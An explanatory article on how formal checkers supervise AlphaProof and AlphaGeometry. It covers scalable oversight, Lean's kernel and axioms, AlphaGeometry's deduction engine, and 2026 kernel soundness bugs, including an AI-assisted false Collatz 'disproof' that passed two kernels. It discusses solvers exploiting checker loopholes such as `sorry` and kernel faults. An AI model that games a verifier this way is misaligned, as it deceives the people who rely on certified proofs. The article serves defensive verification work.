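# Formal proof checkers as supervisors of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry

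## Why a checker can supervise a solver stronger than itself

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry are AI systems from Google DeepMind that prove mathematical theorems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language with a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. AlphaGeometry handles plane geometry with a symbolic deduction engine, a program that uses fixed rules to derive every fact it can from given facts. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind (2024) put at the level of a silver medallist.

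Software, rather than people, checked the proofs from which AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry learned, or derived those proofs itself. This matters outside mathematics because the software is far weaker at mathematics than the systems it helped to train, and a proof checker cannot find a proof of an Olympiad problem.

### When graders fall behind

A common way to train an AI model is to have people grade its answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. The grades are the training signal, the information used to determine which attempts the model should reinforce or imitate. Suppose a model writes two ten-page proofs, one sound and the other with a false step on page seven that the grader misses. Both proofs get full marks, so training reinforces the reasoning behind both. If the flawed proof reads more smoothly, the grader may even give it the better mark, and training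 then teaches the model to write smoothly rather than reason correctly.

Researchers call the general difficulty scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, where the constraint is people's time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used it for the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more graders does not solve this second problem, because the shortage is of competence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both problems, noting that an AI agent may act faster than a person can review, or outside what the reviewer knows.

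Weak graders also tend to defer to the system they are grading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a trap in which people most want AI where expert judgement is scarce, yet need that judgement to know whether the AI is reliable. Evaluators who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

Most proposed remedies try to strengthen the human judge. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides between the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators take over parts of the judging, with people at the top of the hierarchy. Bowman and colleagues tested a much simpler method, letting people question an unreliable chatbot while answering exam and reading-comprehension questions. They did better than the chatbot alone and better than they did unaided. The result is encouraging, but the experimenters chose tasks that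 human specialists could already do, so somebody knew the right answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether debate and similar methods work on loosely defined research tasks, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

There is another way out, for some tasks at least, which is to take the judgement out of judging.

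### Finding and checking

In the seventeenth century, the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, as a prime. By the end of the nineteenth, Édouard Lucas's calculations indicated that it was composite, a product of smaller numbers, but his method could establish this without producing the factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found them and explained how in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903).

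Cole first assembled a table of quadratic remainders, the remainders that square numbers leave on division by 2^67 − 1. Each entry in such a table rules out about half of the candidate factors, so two dozen entries cut sixteen million candidates to one or two. Cole sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers this way and found nothing. (The smaller factor turned out to be about twelve times larger than that.) Cole then changed the target. Any product of two odd numbers *u* and *v* is also a difference of two squares,

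$$uv = \left(\frac{u+v}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{u-v}{2}\right)^2,$$

and a suitable table entry cuts the possible values of *u* + *v* to about a quarter, a faster rate of elimination. Half the sum, Cole worked out, could have the form 1,323,536,760*x* + 1,160,932,384, and further sifting left *x* = 287. This gave

$$2^{67}-1 = 381015982504^2 - 380822274783^2 = 193707721 \times 761838257287.$$

According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole then worked out 2^67 − 1 on the board at a meeting in New York without speaking, multiplied the two factors, and showed that the results agreed. Asked in 1911 how long the search had taken, he replied, "Three years of Sundays." The story comes from the mathematician E. T. Bell and should be treated with caution. Bell's version suggests that Cole exposed Mersenne's mistake, but according to shreevatsa's *How Cole factored 2^67*, others had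 already declared the number composite. The search was clearly difficult, though. According to Pomerance's *A Tale of Two Sieves*, mathematicians could barely factor a hard 20-digit number as late as 1970.

Checking the answer takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. A schoolchild could do it in an afternoon without knowing what a quadratic remainder is, and could reject a wrong pair of factors as reliably as confirm the right one. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei calls this gap between solving and checking the asymmetry of verification. He considers it one of the most important ideas in current AI because tasks that are hard to do and easy to check suit reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial, error and reward.

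### What the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero

Such training had already proved powerful in board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned by imitating the moves of human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that expert data may limit how good a system trained on it can become. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used no expert data. It started from random play and was given only the rules.

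It learned by playing itself. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a set of move probabilities **p** and a forecast *v* of who will win. A search then explores continuations from that position and returns better probabilities, **π**, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the quantity

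$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. Everything in these terms except *z* comes from the program itself or from fixed settings. A few lines of code can compute *z* from a finished board without being able to play Go at all.

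After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. In a side experiment more relevant to supervision, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The comparison is imperfect because self-play kept generating new games while the human collection stayed fixed. But a mechanical verdict makes that unlimited supply of examples possible, which an expert cannot do.

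*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The resulting program, AlphaZero, played 100 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, and lost none. But AlphaZero needed a separate network for each type of game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. The rules of a game can supervise a player to a superhuman level at that game, but they provide no signal about anything else.

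### A referee for mathematics

Most theorems make a claim about infinitely many cases, such as all whole numbers, so nobody can confirm them by trying every case. A proof makes them checkable because it is a finite text, and if each step is valid, the theorem holds for every case. Like Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1, a proof may take years to find, but others can then check it, in this case line by line.

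A machine can check a proof only if both the theorem and the proof are written in a language with exact rules. A theorem written in such a language is called a formal statement. In Lean, a user builds a proof from commands, and a small core program, the kernel, does the final check on the result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent inspired by AlphaZero, with Lean in place of the rules of the game.

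The public test for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry was the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students that began in 1959. Contestants attempt six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, each worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The problems require little advanced theory but much ingenuity.

Lean does two separate jobs for AlphaProof. During training, its verdicts determine which attempts the network learns from. Once AlphaProof has found a proof, the standard version of Lean certifies it by checking a file that contains the complete statement and proof. Cole's audience needed only certification. A checker can likewise certify a proof from an AI system that never trained on its verdicts. Training on those verdicts, however, does not certify answers that a system later gives in ordinary prose.

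Training and certification also tolerate different mistakes. If a correct proof times out during training, the system loses only one example among millions, but if a false proof passes certification, a false theorem is certified as true.

In both jobs the checker receives only the statement and the proof, and it checks every step. This is stricter than a common practice with models that reason in ordinary language, where developers compare the final answer with a known solution, so a bad argument that ends in a lucky guess passes. The checker's verdict does not depend on how the solver found the proof, whether by three days of blind search or by copying the idea from a textbook. A certificate therefore shows that one proof is correct, but it is not evidence that the solver is trustworthy in general or that its next attempt will be any good.

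### Five conditions

The examples so far suggest what a task must offer before a mechanical checker can supervise a stronger solver.

1. Someone can state the task exactly. Even Go needed work here. The scoring rules that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with a different set, the Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any position. In mathematics the formal statement has to say what the mathematician meant. If it does not, the checker will correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

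2. The verdict does not depend on the checker's matching the solver's skill. Multiplication meets this condition, and so does counting up a finished Go board. A longer or stranger proof gives a proof checker more steps to examine, but each is still an application of the same rules. A human grader needs more insight as the proofs get deeper, and at some point runs out.

3. Verdicts are cheap enough to give millions of times. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. AlphaProof's training drew on about 80 million formal statements, many of which it attempted more than once. A person who graded one attempt per statement, at one a minute without sleeping, would need some 150 years. Machine time costs something as well: Hubert and colleagues rebuilt some of Lean's most heavily used commands to run six times faster. AlphaGo Zero saved time by resigning games that its own network considered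 lost, which put the network's opinion in place of the rules. To keep that shortcut honest, its makers had a tenth of the games played to the end and held wrongful resignations below 5%.

4. The checker withstands a solver optimised against it. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a loophole that no honest user would ever hit becomes a target. Lean has an obvious candidate in the command `sorry`, a placeholder that lets people leave a gap in an unfinished proof. With no safeguard, a solver could learn to leave gaps everywhere. AlphaProof's training environment rejects steps that use the placeholder, yet it relies on a similar device of its own to set some goals aside during the search. The certifying check therefore also confirms that the finished proof rests on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

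5. Some attempts succeed. Go satisfies this almost for free, because when two hopeless players meet, one of them still wins. A random string of Lean commands proves practically nothing, and AlphaProof's training discards failed attempts, so a solver that always failed would never change. Hubert and colleagues got around this by starting with human work. Their network first trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. They also let AlphaProof try to disprove statements as well as prove them, so that even a false statement could yield a success to learn from.

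## How Lean checks a proof, and what has to be trusted

How well Lean withstands a solver trained against it depends on how Lean processes a list of commands and then accepts or rejects the proof. One very small theorem is enough to show the whole process.

### From tactics to a proof term

The theorem is that if two claims *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold. In Lean it can look like this:

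```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `Prop` is Lean's name for propositions, so *p* and *q* can be any two claims. The symbol ∧ means "and", and *h* names the assumption that *p* ∧ *q* holds. The claim to prove is between the last colon and `:=`. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, the commands that change what remains to be proved.

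Before the first tactic runs, the proof state contains a single goal:

```
p q : Prop
h : p ∧ q
⊢ q ∧ p
```

The available facts are listed above the last line, and the goal follows the ⊢ sign. A person, or AlphaProof, uses a display like this to pick the next tactic. Here `constructor` splits the goal *q* ∧ *p* into two goals, *q* and *p*, each with the same facts. Since *h* is a proof of *p* ∧ *q*, `h.right` is a proof of *q*, and `exact h.right` closes the first goal. `exact h.left` closes the second, and no goals remain.

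Along the way the tactics have built a second text, the proof term. `constructor` wrote `And.intro` with two gaps after it, and each `exact` filled a gap:

```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This is a small program. `fun` marks a function that takes two propositions and a proof *h* of *p* ∧ *q*, and `And.intro` combines the proofs of the two halves of the result. The program does not contain the tactics that produced it, so whether the kernel accepts it cannot depend on how the solver found them.

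### Propositions as types

Programming languages sort objects into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text, and a compiler uses the types to reject a program that divides text by seven. Lean applies the same system to logic, treating every proposition as a type whose objects are the proofs of that proposition.

A proof of "*p* and *q*" is then a pair containing a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. A proof of "if *p* then *q*" is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. A proof that every whole number has some property is also a function. Given 12, it returns a proof that 12 has the property, so a finite text can cover infinitely many cases. Lean's proposition `False` is a type with no objects, so it should be impossible to prove.

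To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the type given in the statement. In `swap`, *h* has type *p* ∧ *q*, so `h.right` has type *q* and `h.left` has type *p*. `And.intro` takes a proof of any *a* and a proof of any *b* and returns a proof of *a* ∧ *b*. The expression after the arrow therefore has type *q* ∧ *p*, as the statement requires. If `h.left` came first, the expression would have type *p* ∧ *q*, and the kernel would reject it.

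The kernel sometimes has to calculate to compare types. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, gives the example of proving 1 + 1 = 2 by `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves only that a thing equals itself. The two sides look different, so the kernel has to compute 1 + 1 before they match. Besides logical rules, the kernel therefore needs code for evaluating expressions and admitting newly defined types, plus shortcuts that keep all this fast. Several of the faults discovered in 2026 were in those parts.

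### Why a faulty tactic does no harm

Most tactics are far more elaborate than `constructor`. They are large programs that search for proofs, and they have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) records one in the `grind` tactic, which could treat two ways of writing the same string of bits as different values. In one case `grind` then built a proof that the kernel rejected, so the user was left without a proof but Lean did not accept a false theorem.

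*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody needs to trust the software that helps construct a proof, because Lean's kernel will reject an invalid result. Only the kernel has to be trusted, and it handles only a very simple language.

The argument also covers AI systems. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a deductive program checks each one. One valid proof shows that a statement is provable, but no number of failed attempts shows that it isn't. Kang and Kim prove that if no procedure can decide which statements are provable, then a system that gives up after a computable number of attempts will give up on infinitely many provable statements, however good its model is.

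Whether a checked proof can be trusted now depends entirely on the kernel. A soundness bug is a fault that lets the kernel accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, explains that even one such bug is serious because it allows a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows by the rules of logic.

### Axioms, gaps and what each check leaves open

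Lean takes a few facts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a definition lumps objects together, as a twelve-hour clock lumps together 1 and 13, the objects in one lump become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one object, a proof may use such an object without any recipe for finding it.

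`Classical.choice`, combined with the other two axioms, implies that every proposition is either true or false. The theorem `swap` depends on none of the three.

The placeholder `sorry` is also implemented as an axiom, one that can prove any statement. Lean's editor doesn't show its double check mark for a theorem whose own proof contains `sorry`, but it does show the mark if the gap is in an earlier theorem that the proof relies on. The command `#print axioms` can reveal these gaps because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

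A clean axiom list is still easy to misread. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project whose proof at one stage contained a placeholder for an unproved premise. The project replaced the placeholder with an explicit hypothesis in the theorem. That is legitimate, but the theorem then has the form "if the premise holds, then ...", and the axiom list does not show this condition. At another stage, the project's list of permitted axioms was loosened, which let an unfinished proof through until an audit caught the change fourteen minutes later. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that the command that lists axioms can also miss those that enter through imported type definitions, and uses a separate script instead.

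Lean's developers recommend stricter checks as the stakes rise:

| Check | What it adds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Double check mark in the editor | The kernel accepted this proof, given everything before it | Gaps or extra axioms in earlier results |
| `#print axioms` | Normally exposes `sorry` and non-standard axioms | Assumptions inside the statement; code that slips a theorem past the kernel |
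| `lean4checker` | The kernel checks the stored proofs again | Faults in the kernel; forged files |
| `comparator` | The build runs in a sandbox, and the theorem must match a statement in a separate trusted file | Faults in the kernel, the sandbox or `comparator`; a trusted statement that misses its author's meaning |

Which of these is enough depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference considers the check mark sufficient for honest work in everyday use. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, alongside code written to trick the user. Even without any intention to deceive, a model can produce a proof that exploits a fault.

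Users sometimes bypass the kernel for speed. In native evaluation, compiled code does a long calculation and Lean takes the answer as an axiom. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) is about the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 3x3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2. Its main formal proof relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library, as well as the kernel. The paper also reports a toy test in which the compiled code no longer matched the definitions, and Lean accepted a proof of `False`. In the paper's second formal proof, the kernel does every calculation. Outside checkers cannot verify compiled calculations because they have no access to Lean's compiler. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), which uses 25 compiled checks, notes that a checker such as lean4lean could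 examine the rest of its proof only if Lean recorded those 25 results as axioms.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports a shorter test that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard offered in November 2026. It checks whether the statement is the right one, whether the file compiles, whether the file proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Events that summer had made the last check hard to dismiss as a formality.

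### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. It was still unproved on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that AI had helped to produce. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted it. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust and updated it for the current generation of Lean in January 2024, as he announced in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* (Bailey, 2024).

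The disproof was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the fault. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. A patched version is dated the same day.

The kernel had failed to check one kind of parameter in types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles these types by building auxiliary definitions, and the parameter dropped out of those definitions before the kernel had checked it. De Moura classes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Ordinary Lean files could not trigger the bug, because the front end, which translates users' text into proof terms, makes the missing check itself. Triggering it required metaprogramming, in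 this case Lean code that sends a definition straight to the kernel.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the fault could also let any theorem through `comparator`.

Nanoda's failure is more instructive, because nanoda did make the check that the official kernel skipped. The copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated fault, which Jeremy Chen had reported and a newer version had already fixed. The false proof exploited both faults. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the non-profit that develops it, the Lean FRO, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find the kernel fault.

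Lean4lean, a kernel by Mario Carneiro, had inherited the same fault because it handles newly defined types with a port of the official code. Carneiro's project also aims to prove that the kernel follows Lean's theory, but in August 2026 the proof did not yet cover these types. De Moura argues that extending the proof to them would have exposed the fault.

Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could express the attack. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also forge Lean's compiled files or alter memory, and the kernel has to refuse a bad definition wherever it comes from. His argument is just as strong for proofs from a trained model, since a strong solver may find tricks that the designers of a command filter didn't think of.

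People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, another system for checking proofs. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, declined to gloat for that reason.

### The bug hunt of August 2026

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Lean had patched another soundness bug on 22 July, the same week as the Collatz fault, after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This second bug did not affect `comparator`.

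Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The release of 10 August lists a dozen changes to the kernel from this period. Five fix what the Lean Language Reference calls soundness bugs or issues, including the two from July. Two of these five bugs could have let a false proof past `comparator`. Nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam had reported by the start of August.

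The search went on, and Lean's postmortem of 24 August dealt with the hunt as a whole. By then its developers had closed three more routes to a proof of `False`, all reported by Selsam using OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), dated 21 August, gives the repairs:

- **A shortcut for comparing terms.** The kernel kept a record of terms it had found equal and chained the entries together. Its equality test is cautious and sometimes fails to recognise equal terms, so chaining made an answer depend on which comparisons had come earlier.
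- **A test for propositions.** Given certain malformed terms, the kernel concluded that they were not propositions when it should have rejected them. This switched off a safeguard.
- **A memory error.** A counter in Lean's runtime, the support code that runs beneath the kernel, could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

None of these faults would come up in ordinary source code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, such as an AI.

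A fault outside the kernel could mislead people too. While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, the security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in a function that cuts up text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying its check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem.

In the month to 21 August, Lean's developers quickly repaired at least eight soundness faults. The faults were programming mistakes, and the search found no flaw in Lean's underlying logic. However, the official kernel of early July did not withstand a strong solver that was looking for faults. A solver in training looks only for proofs that pass, but across millions of attempts it could reach the same faults if its environment allowed metaprogramming. An environment that allows only ordinary tactics would block most of the routes to these faults.

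### Several kernels at once

A user can guard against a mistake in one kernel by also running another. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, says a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, but the record from the summer is more mixed. Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault. Nanoda did not, but it accepted the false proof that exploited the faulty test for propositions. Lean's developers believe lean4lean lacks that fault. Nanoda rejected the proofs that exploited the comparison shortcut, and the memory error did not affect it because it does not use Lean's runtime.

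For the Collatz fault and each of the three August faults, at least one up-to-date outside kernel seems to have been immune, though not always the same one. This is a good reason to run several outside kernels and keep them up to date.

Lean proof checkers are now easy to find. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 in late November 2026, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, though some of the 36 were variants of one another. The site tests them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all rejected every invalid proof, but nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one, so having a few good checkers matters more than having many. A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can see the tests and many of the invalid proofs are based on known faults.

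Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, added a single command for such checking. `lake check` exports a project and checks it again with the official kernel inside a sandbox. A stricter mode adds nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. In its roadmap to February 2027, the Lean FRO also plans a mode that skips the kernel when building a project, so that checking becomes a separate step with whichever kernel the user prefers.

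### Kernels with proofs of their own

Testing can expose faults in a kernel, but only a proof about the kernel can show that none remain. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Con-leche is the first kernel in Lean itself to come with a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. `False` becomes the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept one. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that caused the Collatz trouble anywhere in con-leche's checking code.

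The protection does little to slow checking. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes about two-thirds as many instructions as the official kernel. In the Lean Kernel Arena tests, it rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and gave no verdict on the other three, which is inconvenient but not dangerous, since it accepted none of them.

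The proof assumes that the set theory in which it builds the model is itself consistent. More careful work cannot remove this assumption because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory able to express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A consistency proof therefore has to rely on another theory that needs at least as much trust. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* notes that Lean's logic is slightly stronger than the standard set theory of mathematicians, so the model needs a correspondingly strong set theory. Few mathematicians worry about this assumption, since a contradiction in standard set theory would affect far more than Lean.

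Relying on con-leche's proof is also somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked it, and that kernel had just been found to contain faults that AI systems could exploit. This is a reasonable concern because an AI system wrote the proof. But other kernels can check the same proof, and a false result would then have to pass all of them.

Con-leche's proof covers its Lean code, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler produces from it. A mistake in the compiler, the runtime or the library for large numbers could still produce a wrong verdict. August's memory error was this kind of fault. To address this gap, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking method. The two kernels use different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura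 considers it very unlikely that both would contain the same bug. Running both therefore gives strong protection, although con-ron's guarantee depends on Aeneas representing the Rust program correctly.

Neither proof covers the hardware. A processor can miscalculate, and an electrical fault can flip a bit in memory. Lean's strictest mode includes a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects certain kinds of memory corruption. Repeating the check on a different machine is a simple further precaution, because random faults are unlikely to make both machines accept a proof they should reject. A design flaw shared by both processors could do so, and no proof about a kernel would rule that out.

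## AlphaGeometry: a deduction engine that writes its own training examples

None of these safeguards apply to AlphaGeometry, because it does not use Lean. When Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof, Mathlib still lacked basic notions of Olympiad geometry such as incircles and congruence, and many problems were impractical even to state. AlphaGeometry uses its own small language. Its symbolic deduction engine, DDAR (Deductive Database Arithmetic Reasoning), derives facts and determines when a proof is finished.

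### Deriving everything that follows

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented the first version of AlphaGeometry in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. Its language has nine predicates, or kinds of statement, about points. They can express that two segments are equal, two lines are parallel or perpendicular, three points lie on a line, four points lie on a circle, two angles or two ratios of lengths are equal, and an angle or a ratio has a given value.

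A classical theorem shows how the engine uses them. Take a triangle ABC and a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC, and CH to AB. Then AH is perpendicular to BC, which means that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in one point. With the goal after the question mark, the predicates are:

```
perp b h a c
perp c h a b
? perp a h b c
```

Suppose the figure also contains D, where BH meets AC, and E, where CH meets AB. The "deductive database" half of DDAR applies fixed rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". An older collection of such rules, by Shang-Ching Chou and colleagues, has 75. Here they give three results:

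1. BDC and BEC are right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on one circle.
2. ADH and AEH are right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on another circle.
3. A chord makes the same angle at every point of its circle. The angle from AH to AB therefore equals the angle from BD to DE, and that equals the angle from BC to CE.

The other half of DDAR does algebra. It gives each line a direction *s*, measured as an angle from the horizontal, with 180° counting as 0°. The angle between two lines is then a difference of directions, so the last result and the premise that CH is perpendicular to AB become

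$$s(AB)-s(AH)=s(CE)-s(BC), \qquad s(AB)-s(CE)=90^\circ.$$

Rearranging gives *s*(AH) − *s*(BC) = 90°, which is the theorem.

Ratios fit the same scheme through logarithms, since AB:CD = EF:GH means that log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Every equality thus becomes a row of coefficients in a large table, and DDAR simplifies the table by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Trinh and colleagues give an example with the inputs *a* − *b* = *b* − *c*, *d* − *c* = *a* − *d* and *b* − *c* = *c* − *e*, from which the engine finds that *b* = *d*. (The first two make both 2*b* and 2*d* equal to *a* + *c*.)

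The engine alternates between its two halves. It adds new facts from the rules to the table as rows and passes new equalities from the table back to the rules, until neither produces anything more. In the first version, this took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

However, DDAR does not add new points. Given only A, B, C and H, it has no circles to use and stops before proving the goal. Something else has to supply D and E, and such auxiliary constructions have been the hard part of automated geometry since the field began in 1959.

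### Random figures as training data

Anyone can make a factoring problem with a known answer by multiplying two primes. AlphaGeometry's training data comes from a similar trick.

A program draws a random figure, adding one object at a time so that the conditions cannot contradict each other. DDAR then derives every fact it can. For each fact, a traceback procedure works backwards through the deductions to find the premises that the fact depends on. Suppose the figure contains points A, B, C, H, D and E, and DDAR derives that AH is perpendicular to BC. The traceback shows that the proof needs D and E, but the lines AH and BC can be drawn without them. The program therefore moves D and E from the premises to the start of the proof, as constructions. The result is a problem that DDAR cannot solve alone, along with a correct solution.

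A language model trained on such examples has to learn to find the missing points from the bare statement. This is harder than the engine's task, in which all the points are already given, so the model can learn a skill from the examples that the engine lacks.

Early on, many of the training examples contained constructions that had little to do with the proof. Trinh and colleagues removed these by dropping each subset of the auxiliary points in turn and rerunning DDAR to check whether the goal still followed.

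AlphaGeometry's developers sampled nearly a billion sets of premises and ran the process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used auxiliary constructions. The longest proof had 247 steps. None of the 30 Olympiad problems in the test set appeared among the theorems. The process used no human proofs or problems, although people wrote the rules, the language and the list of constructions, which includes ready-made items such as the centroid of a triangle.

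### Proposing and checking

The first version's language model was small, with 151 million parameters. It learned to predict the next symbol in the synthetic proofs, training first on all 100 million and then on the 9 million with constructions.

On a new problem, DDAR runs first. If it does not reach the goal, the model proposes a construction, such as the midpoint of a side, and DDAR runs again with the extra point. The search keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions and continues until DDAR derives the goal or 16 rounds have passed.

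The first AlphaGeometry learned only by imitating synthetic proofs, and *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) states that the second version uses no reinforcement learning either. The deduction engine, DDAR, supervises the model by writing correct examples before training and checking the model's proposals afterwards. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which changed after every batch of games, AlphaGeometry's model does not change when DDAR accepts or rejects a proposal.

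With this arrangement, an untrained model doesn't need to find occasional proofs by itself to start learning, as it would when training against a checker, because every example starts out as a proved fact. The arrangement also reduces the problem of loopholes. Training rewards the model for resembling valid proofs, not for getting past DDAR, so the model has no particular reason to learn to exploit the engine's bugs. The search still creates some pressure towards exploiting them, since it tries thousands of constructions and stops at the first one that DDAR accepts.

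The drawback is that AlphaGeometry learns nothing from the problems it fails to solve. Its training also includes few examples of features that are rare in random figures. Chervonyi and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, together with breaking problems into parts, could help solve the Olympiad problems that the system still can't.

The 2024 results came from 30 Olympiad problems set since 2000, chosen because the language could express them. DDAR solved 14 alone, 15 with GPT-4 proposing constructions, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the trained model. Trinh and colleagues estimate that an average gold medallist would solve 25.9, counting partial marks as fractions of a problem. The model's training data included plain deductions, which contain no constructions. With a model trained only on proofs with constructions, the system solved 21, presumably because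 a useful proposal depends on what DDAR can do by itself.

### The second version

AlphaGeometry 2 improved nearly every part of the original system. Its language for stating problems can express 88% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The new language adds "find the angle" questions, linear equations between lengths or angles, and statements about movement, such as that one point stays on a fixed circle while another moves. It also allows points defined by three or more conditions together, which a program cannot simply construct one after another.

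DDAR also now accepts two names for the same point, which allows proofs that the first version could not do. Suppose lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to start from a point X′ where *a* meets the circle, prove that X′ also lies on *b*, and conclude that X and X′ are the same point.

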